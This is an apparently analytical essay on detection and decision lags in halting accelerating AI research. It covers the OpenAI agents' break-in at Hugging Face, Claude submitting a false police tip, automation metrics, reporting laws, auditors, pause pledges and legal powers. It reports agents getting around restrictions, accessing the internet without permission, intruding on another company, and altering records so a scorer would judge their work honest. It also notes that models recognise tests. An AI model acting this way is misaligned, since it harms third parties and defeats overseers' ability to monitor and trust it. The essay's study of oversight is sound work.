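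### The Hugging Face incident by date

The best-documented case of detection lag is the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August 2026, a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Together they give enough dates to calculate the lag from several starting points.

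There are also three reasonable end points. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on 19 July. They connected it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

| Starting point | Date | Days to 19 July | Days to 20 July | Days to 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message between agents | 12 May | 68 | 69 | 70 |
| First successful unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 54 | 55 | 56 |
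| Security alert, after which staff let the test continue | 27 June | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Internal security response | 5 July | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Intrusion ends | 13 July | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Press accounts mostly used the short lags. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted from 11 July, while Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the company didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards. Both fairly measure how long OpenAI took to notice a crime against another company, but they are too short for judging a halt, because by 11 July the agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks. Counting from 12 May is arguably too early, since a note asking other agents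 for a missing file is odd but not dangerous. The best starting point is probably 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI understood what had happened 55 days later.

OpenAI had some evidence of the danger for most of those 55 days. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were passing messages to each other, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, the security team found a serious compromise, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. But the leaders of that response didn't know about the message exchange or didn't see its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging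 Face's systems.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios writes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

This makes it hard to apply the definition of detection lag. The on-call staff looked at the activity on 27 June and could apparently have had the test stopped. If that counts as recognition, the detection lag from 26 May was 32 days, and the other 23 days were a decision lag that began with a wrong decision. The total is the same either way, but the remedy is different, because a better alarm would have done little to help people who had already investigated one and judged it harmless.

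Forlini puts more of the blame on the monitoring, with some reason. The systems didn't alert the researchers running the test, and OpenAI missed the intrusion while it was going on. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on a sample of the agents' records, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. So OpenAI already had a working detector but had left it out of the test, which it ran with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

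Hugging Face did better, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal report, though it didn't know who was responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face went public, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, but staff connected it to the attack only when the two companies compared stolen credentials. OpenAI reported that the model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, and it ended all training and inference for the main model on 25 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

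The agents left a lot of evidence. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, according to Forlini. But the agents also worked on altering the records of their actions to convince the test's automatic scorer that they had solved the tasks honestly. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. As far as the investigators found, the agents were not trying to hide a takeover from the staff, but agents that were would go after the same logs and sensors.

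### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a week after the intrusion began, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been classed as spam and had not reached a detective.

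Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), which was 81 days after the tip. Mitchell (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, writes that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If so, discovery took up most of the 81 days, and Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks later. The public learned of the tip on 9 October from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers cases of Claude working around access restrictions on other websites. Anthropic considers all of them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

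The harm was close to nil, which probably helps explain the delay. Nobody who received the tip complained, because nobody had read it. The model hadn't escaped from anything either, since the task involved real websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of recent internal tests for cases where unreleased models escaped their test environments. A search like that would have missed a released model filling in a form on a public website, because automated searches find the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

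### From incidents to a takeoff

The two incidents show that detection can lag by about two months at two of the leading developers, both of which employ large safety teams and keep detailed records, though two cases are too few to establish how long detection usually takes. A plan that assumes recognition within a day or two needs an explanation of what has changed since July.

The sample is also biased towards short detection lags because it omits incidents that nobody has detected yet, which may include those with the longest lags. And in the Hugging Face case a victim was also investigating, whereas research that accelerates inside one company has no victim to raise the alarm.

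Detection lags may be shorter in future. Neither company was prepared for what happened in July, and both have since tightened their monitoring. Anthropic now runs a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a suspicious action before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When the classifier works, it cuts the technical part of the detection lag to almost nothing for the behaviours it covers. Someone still has to understand the alert, and that step failed at OpenAI on 27 June. The rate of false alarms also matters, because staff learn to ignore a system that raises too many.

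A company is unlikely to overlook a real takeoff the way Anthropic overlooked a web form, because hundreds of researchers would see experiments finishing sooner and models improving faster. But they might see this as success, since faster research is what the company is trying to achieve. There may be no moment at which an employee feels obliged to report that research is moving too fast. Recognising a takeoff therefore requires measurements, and agreement in advance about which results would be alarming.

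### Indicators of onset

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, the fullest list of candidates. Some track how much research AI does, some track how fast AI improves, and the rest track whether people can still oversee the process. The table shows the ones that seem most useful for spotting the start of a software intelligence explosion, along with Anthropic's measure of autonomous work.

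| Indicator | What a change could mean | How often companies report it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI is becoming able to take over more research | Commonly, often with a new model |
| Share of research work AI completes with only high-level supervision | AI is actually taking it over | Anthropic published a rise from March to August 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Researchers are getting faster | Occasional surveys |
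| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Software is improving faster | Proposed as a yearly comparison |
| Division of computing power among activities | AI researchers are using chips that once served other work | No standard method of classifying use |
| AI's role in major research decisions | People are giving up control of direction | Proposed as a survey at each such decision |
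| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Control is weakening | When a company discovers and discloses them |

Scores on research tasks can give the earliest warning, since a model has to be able to do the work before it can replace anyone. But tests are tidier than real research, and a high score doesn't show how close a company is to automation. Tests also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by early 2026, so Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey that small is a poor basis for an alarm, though it can reasonably support a judgement about one model.

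The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and are becoming harder to monitor. Reassuring test results are therefore less trustworthy than they once were.

Counting code has other problems. In a July note on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggests several reasons why a large increase in code might not mean an equal increase in research. AI might write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It might also produce code more than 20 times as fast for minor jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, and such code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. METR wants companies to collect data on how the amount of code relates to the value of the research.

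The share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a more relevant measure. If that share grew at a constant rate at Anthropic, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, it doubled about once a month. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so at that rate automation could go from negligible to a quarter of all research between one report and the next without anyone outside knowing. Growth has to slow as the share approaches 100%, but by then the company would be near full automation, where most models of a takeoff begin.

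An evaluator could instead measure the pace of progress directly. In the worked example of a 17-month takeoff, progress reaches 1.3 times its original pace after 4.5 months. If an estimate of 1.3 had the same proportional uncertainty as METR's November estimate for Anthropic, its interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.9, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the pace hadn't changed. At about eight months, with progress at 1.7 times its original pace, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.5, and the speed-up would be clear. An evaluator relying on this measure alone would therefore probably recognise the acceleration between the fifth and the eighth month. The time needed to take the measurement, which was 11 weeks in METR's case, would add to that delay.

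Daily internal data would help, and so would combining indicators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in important decisions while the number of defects in its work also rises. Either alone might be harmless, but together they would suggest that people are handing over control to a system that is making more mistakes. A company's chip use may be a particularly good indicator, because running a very large automated workforce takes a great deal of inference, and the company needs to keep track of its computing power anyway. However, there is no consistent way to separate research by AI agents from other uses.

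*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes checking how many defects slipped past human and automated review, and how long people took to find them. These figures help show whether oversight is getting worse, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that they lag behind the problem. It also points out that Anthropic has published several relevant measures without proposing thresholds at which they would trigger limits. Without a threshold, a measure can rise for months before anyone has to treat it as a warning.

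Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would help track automation in general but could conceal a takeoff at a single company, so a halt would need figures for each developer.

### When the reporting clock starts

Two American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Kwon and Casper explain.

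These limits apply only after a company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it may take to learn of one. Suppose both laws had covered the Hugging Face incident and it had counted as critical. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so New York would have required a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. Those dates are 58 and 70 days into the incident, counting from 26 May. OpenAI told the public on 21 July anyway, so neither deadline would have changed anything. The 12 days between the two deadlines are also far fewer than the 55 days that passed before OpenAI made the connection.

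A strict reporting deadline can give a company a reason not to look too closely, since the deadline applies only to what the company has discovered. One remedy is to start the countdown when any employee observes a listed warning sign, such as unauthorised internet access. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report to New York in late May. Regulators would also receive many more reports of harmless events and would need staff to sort through them.

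Incident reporting is even less useful for detecting acceleration, because a company whose research is speeding up smoothly has no incident to report. Kwon and Casper make the broader point that regulators may learn of an accident without having seen the normal operations that led up to it, and regulators need to know what normal looks like to recognise a dangerous change.

Both states also require large developers to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. This is frequent compared with most regulation, but Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, yet neither law defines the word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent means of checking them. Between reports, each company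 decides which changes to a model are important enough to disclose. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single adjustment seemed worth reporting.

A quarterly report could also be about three months out of date by the time the next one arrives. The last three doublings of software in the worked example could all fall between two reports.

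European rules have a different weakness. Developers must give regulators detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place it on the market, but for models that stay inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of safety procedures. Sources disagree on whether developers must report serious incidents involving these internal models. Kwon and Casper read the European code of practice as requiring such reports throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. The Next Web, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubts that the reporting rules cover the internal model that did most of the work in the July breach. This question should be settled before an emergency.

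Employees can also report danger. California requires large developers to give their staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation, and protects certain safety staff who report dangers. New York's law has no equivalent. Rules like California's would help most when an employee understands the danger and the managers won't listen. At OpenAI in May, the team that saw the first signs may not have realised there was anything to report.

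### Auditors inside the companies

An embedded auditor is an outsider who works inside a company and can see its systems and records as events happen. Chan and colleagues recommend considering such auditors for some frontier developers, or having independent evaluators test models before internal deployment. They cite as precedents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks. Kwon and Casper note that the nuclear inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. Amodei also asked for embedded evaluators in his September essay. Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

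The dates of the Hugging Face incident suggest how much time an auditor could save. If an auditor had read the alert of 27 June, disagreed with the on-call staff and persuaded someone senior, OpenAI would have recognised the problem 23 days earlier. If the internal team had told an auditor what it saw in late May, that could have saved up to 55 days. An auditor who reported directly to a government would also spare it the wait for a company to file a report, though this is a small part of the total delay.

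These are upper limits, because an auditor might have agreed with the on-call staff, who knew the systems better. But an auditor would have had less reason to keep the test running, and would have had the job of connecting the May observation with the June alert and the July outage. It seems that nobody at OpenAI had that job. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response, which could bring some of the same benefit without an outsider.

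Outside investigators have so far worked mostly after the fact and on the companies' terms. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. METR praised this as an excellent precedent for independent investigation, and it was unusually open for the industry. But the transcripts left out most of the period when an earlier warning was possible, and the findings appeared 36 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. METR's autumn stay at Anthropic was closer to embedding, but it produced a single, heavily redacted assessment. A halt would need somebody who reads the same figures every week and can send them to a government unredacted.

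Auditors can't personally follow thousands of agents working around the clock, so most monitoring will have to be automatic. Auditors would then check that the monitors are running on internal models, including in tests with reduced safeguards, and that staff can't dismiss a serious alert on their own. They could also run what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls oversight red-teaming, in which testers instruct a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. This would measure the detection rate before a real emergency. It wouldn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted, and a model might behave differently in an artificial setting.

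The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the question of what to report. Reactors have established limits for temperature and pressure, so an inspector knows what a reading above them means. Nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for automated research. An auditor who saw the share of autonomous work climb as it did at Anthropic would have learned something important, but without a threshold could only offer an opinion on how serious it was. Someone else would have to decide whether it justified stopping.

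## Deciding to stop: developers and governments compared

A developer's managers can stop their own company's frontier AI work the same day without asking anyone, but they can't stop a rival's. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but first someone has to tell it about the danger and persuade it to act, and its lawyers have to find a legal power that covers the case.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of how quickly a developer acts in practice. The company ended all work with the main model five days after its staff connected their agents to the intrusion. The decision was fairly easy because it concerned one model that had already broken into another company. Stopping a whole research programme because it is going suspiciously well would be much harder.

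### Promises to pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) sets out a five-step plan, the most developed so far, for a stop that developers would run themselves.

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and restricts access to similar models already in use.
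3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's plan treats danger as a property of a particular model, which fits the risk from weapons knowledge better than the risk from runaway research. They want developers to stop publishing related research, but are "less certain" that developers should stop doing it. In a software-driven takeoff, that research would be the dangerous activity. They also relay advice that developers plan in advance which other projects will use idle chips. This makes a pause cheaper, but those projects could include automated research.

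The paper does not specify what counts as failing a test or which models count as similar, and both questions would cause arguments in an emergency. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined.

In the same month, Anthropic made a firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, those others would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

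The June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* brought back a weaker version. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow its work or stop for a while, provided that the other leading developers did so too and that their compliance could be verified. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the further conditions that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

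Some coverage made the essay sound more urgent than it was. The headline on Nolan's (2026) report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, presented the company as urging a global pause, but Anthropic had asked only for the option of one. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the essay, compared the situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The Internet Governance Project (2026) rejected the premise because it doubts that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system.

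Conditional promises can fail to produce a halt even if everyone is sincere. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to stop once the other has verifiably stopped, both can carry on indefinitely without breaking their word. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and a trusted signal for everyone to stop at the same moment is enough to solve it. A prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather continue even if the other stopped, is harder to solve because it also requires penalties. The June essay describes an assurance problem, but a halt designed on that basis would fail if commercial pressure were stronger than the companies admit.

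### Why a developer hesitates to go first

A developer that stops alone can expect to lose customers, researchers and its technical lead, and may also lose influence over what happens next. Anthropic concedes, in an essay Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

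The safety argument against stopping alone is reasonable, but a company would also want to continue for profit, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive it is acting on. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed it, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision as evidence.

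The February decision removed a promise that employees and journalists could have held Anthropic to. But it also showed that the promise was weak as a standby halt, because Anthropic could delete it without anyone's consent. In November, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That sets a much higher bar for stopping than the 2023 policy did, and leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

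Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), has suggested a less demanding form of unilateral restraint. The company with the top-ranked model would stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else kept access to it. Howard thinks the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it is, but the second-ranked company could use the top model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop in turn, while the company it had overtaken started again. The rule would slow whoever was ahead, but it wouldn't stop a takeoff. It would also reduce the concentration of power, which is Howard's real concern, as he doesn't want to slow self-improvement at all.

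### The antitrust problem

Developers who are afraid to stop first could agree to stop together, but this might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without doing so. A coordinated pause is formally an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

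Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, but each company has little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal pact carries the most risk. The risk is intermediate if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still suppress another company's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

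Citing safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to pause. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that price competition would endanger the public in a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. A court might treat catastrophic risk from AI differently, but the companies would wait years for a ruling while facing the threat of triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general. In an emergency, executives might call each other and accept the legal risk, but more probably their lawyers would ask for time to think. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and clear rules on safety pauses could remove this delay.

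### How the US government suspended two models

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on access to advanced models before their release. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the order as a voluntary framework, and the law firm King & Spalding says an earlier draft reportedly proposed a 90-day review period, also voluntary. The government used compulsion ten days after issuing the order.

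According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models, and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic removed access for every customer that day, less than seven hours after receiving the order. The Commerce Department terminated the directive 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation.

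The length of the decision lag isn't public. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, writes that the directive reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The report raised fears in the White House about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Neither RANE's account nor Anthropic's statement says when the government received Amazon's report. A halt would depend on how long officials take to check such a report and choose a legal power.

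Officials may not have spent long checking the concern. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of it and that the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor, known security flaws. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, but the government did withdraw the order within three weeks.

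Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive was much narrower than a halt would have to be. It applied to one developer and restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic's statement doesn't mention any order to stop training or internal research. Losing access may have hampered the company's foreign researchers, but AI agents have no nationality, and under a ban of this kind an American employee could presumably keep thousands of them at work on the next model. Delaying a release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same period, doesn't interrupt internal deployment either.

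### Which powers could order a halt

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project claimed that the US government could already make companies pace frontier development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". A commenter replied that no existing statute mentions training runs, limits on capabilities or the allocation of computing power, so the government would have to stretch a law written for something else.

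Export controls are the fastest candidate for a government-ordered halt. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments, which is why a letter could take effect in an evening. The Commerce Department could send similar letters to every developer on the same day. But the law is about sending technology to foreigners, and would be hard to read as letting the government stop American staff from training a model on American chips.

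The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency, which he can do with just a signature. However, the threat must come largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve some foreign interest. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post expects judges to be equally sceptical of other new uses of the act.

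The Defense Production Act lets a president direct how companies allocate materials and services for national defence. Presidents have used it to make factories produce more. Ordering data centres to do less would reverse its usual purpose. The same reader expects a court to object to that too.

Other readers thought this was too legalistic. One pointed out that the executive branch had already been giving Anthropic and OpenAI orders without clear legal authority. Another doubted that the lack of a statute would stop a government that believed a company was building an uncontrollable weapon.

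The two sides are partly addressing different questions: how quickly a halt can start and how long it can last. A quick halt only requires companies to obey, and Anthropic obeyed an order within hours even though it rejected the order's factual basis. The critics of legalism therefore have the better evidence on speed. But a company can obey an order and sue days later, and a single district judge can suspend the order while the case continues. A halt with a weak legal basis could start in a day and end in a few weeks, perhaps before anyone had made the models safer. Commerce withdrew the June directive before a court ruled on its merits.

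A regulation would last longer but take longer to write. The normal process of draft, comment and final rule takes 12 to 24 months, according to the reader. Agencies can skip the comment period if they show good cause, such as an emergency, but they still need statutory authority over the subject.

### How long a new law takes

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law. The time this takes varies greatly, as the dates of five laws show.

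| Law | Crisis | Start of crisis | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 11 September attacks | 11 Sept 2001 | 18 Sept 2001 | 7 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 15 Sept 2008 | 3 Oct 2008 | 18 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 11 September attacks | 11 Sept 2001 | 26 Oct 2001 | 45 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy | 2 Dec 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 |
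| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 15 Sept 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 674 |

Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts, took almost eight months, and Dodd-Frank, which rewrote financial regulation, took just over 22 months. Sarbanes-Oxley took only 166 days from the introduction of the bill and Dodd-Frank 231, but a government facing a takeoff would also have to go through the months before a bill was introduced.

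Congress passed the bank rescue 18 days after the bankruptcy and Dodd-Frank almost two years after it. The rescue gave the Treasury money and broad discretion, while Dodd-Frank set detailed, permanent rules for a whole industry. A law that only let an official stop frontier development for a limited time would be more like the rescue. But Congress passed all the fast laws after a disaster that everyone could see, and accelerating research inside a company might not cause a comparable one until it was too late.

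A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimates that it would take four to six years to get from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, because a new law usually needs an agency, a budget and then regulations. This is plausible for ordinary regulation but too pessimistic for a halt. Congress can pass a law that binds companies from the day the president signs it, without waiting for an agency to fill in the details. Another commenter recommended drafting the bill now, so that it is ready when an incident creates the political will, but this would save only the time needed to write it. Passing the law in advance would reduce the legal part of the decision lag to the time it takes to use the power.

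### The European route

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission gained this power 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. That was 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, long enough for a developer to start and finish a three-month training run, and an investigation is only the first step in a case.

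The Commission's reach is also limited. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts the July testing beyond its authority. Even if they are wrong, the power to restrict market access only affects models sold in Europe. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers in California would lose little from a European ban. The Commission hasn't yet had to handle a case it considered an emergency, so 136 days may overstate how long it would take in one.

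### The White House Accord

The US government also has a direct arrangement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is two pages long, including the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

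Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
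- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the four requires a company to stop. The companies promise to fix problems promptly, but the Accord sets no level of danger at which they must stop work while they do so, and it gives nobody outside a company the authority to make them stop. It is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers accept only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

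The first deadlines were set on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' findings have no deadline.

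A company can also revoke the access of auditors it hires voluntarily. Two commenters on the AI Futures Project's post compared METR's access to Anthropic with that of bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. A developer has little reason to restrict an auditor whose findings do it no harm, but much more once an audit might interrupt training.

Still, the Accord could shorten a future decision. Officials now have a group whose job is to talk to all six companies. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies' own board committees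 could be even more useful. A board resolution would be enough to give each committee standing authority to stop its company's frontier work, and to keep a member on call. An auditor's warning could then reach someone able to act without first going through managers whose bonuses depend on the next model.

### Rehearsing the decision

Governments rehearse other emergencies with tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of officials and respond to an invented crisis. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run such exercises on AI, called "Infinite Potential". The AI Futures Project ran its own while writing *AI 2027*. These exercises can show which facts players ask for before they will act, and where they disagree about who is in charge.

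Tabletop exercises are a poor guide to how fast a real government would decide. The organisers announce the crisis, so nobody has to notice it. The players are already assembled, and the organisers fix the length of each round, often fitting months of fictional time into an afternoon. A quick decision in an exercise therefore gives at best a lower limit on how long a real one would take. An unannounced drill would be more informative. An auditor would send the task force a realistic warning on an ordinary weekend, and somebody would record how long it took for a lawyer to approve an order and for an official with the necessary authority to sign it. Until someone runs such a drill, the June directive is the best evidence of how fast the American government can decide, though the crucial first date is missing.

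### Stopping first, then extending the stop

Developers can act faster than governments, but governments can stop more companies, so a halt could begin with a developer and then be extended by a government. The developer that discovers the danger would stop its work immediately and send its evidence to the government. The government would then order rivals to stop the same kind of work for a short fixed period while officials and outside experts examine the evidence. If they find that the danger is real, the government would issue a longer order under a statute.

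How much the first company to stop loses depends mostly on how soon the government makes its rivals stop too. If the government did so within three days, rivals would gain at most three days, which a board could reasonably accept. If it took as long as the Commission has taken since July, a rival could train a whole new model. A government that wanted developers to stop early would therefore have to promise them a quick decision on whether to extend the stop, and practise making one.

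The sequence would also fit the conditional pledge Anthropic made in June. If compliance could be verified, an order covering every American developer would meet much of the pledge's condition. It would also provide the common signal developers need in an assurance problem, where each is willing to stop only if it expects the others to. The order would not cover developers in other countries, whom Anthropic also wants included.

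The sequence is legally safer than a pact because the first company acts alone, leaving no agreement for a court to condemn. Its rivals stop because the government orders them to, and Felstead notes that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. He would like Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, though he sees no sign that it will soon. Companies would still have to be careful about what they told each other. Alaga and Schuett suggest notifying rivals through a third party, such as a shared auditor or a regulator, which would avoid some of the antitrust concerns.

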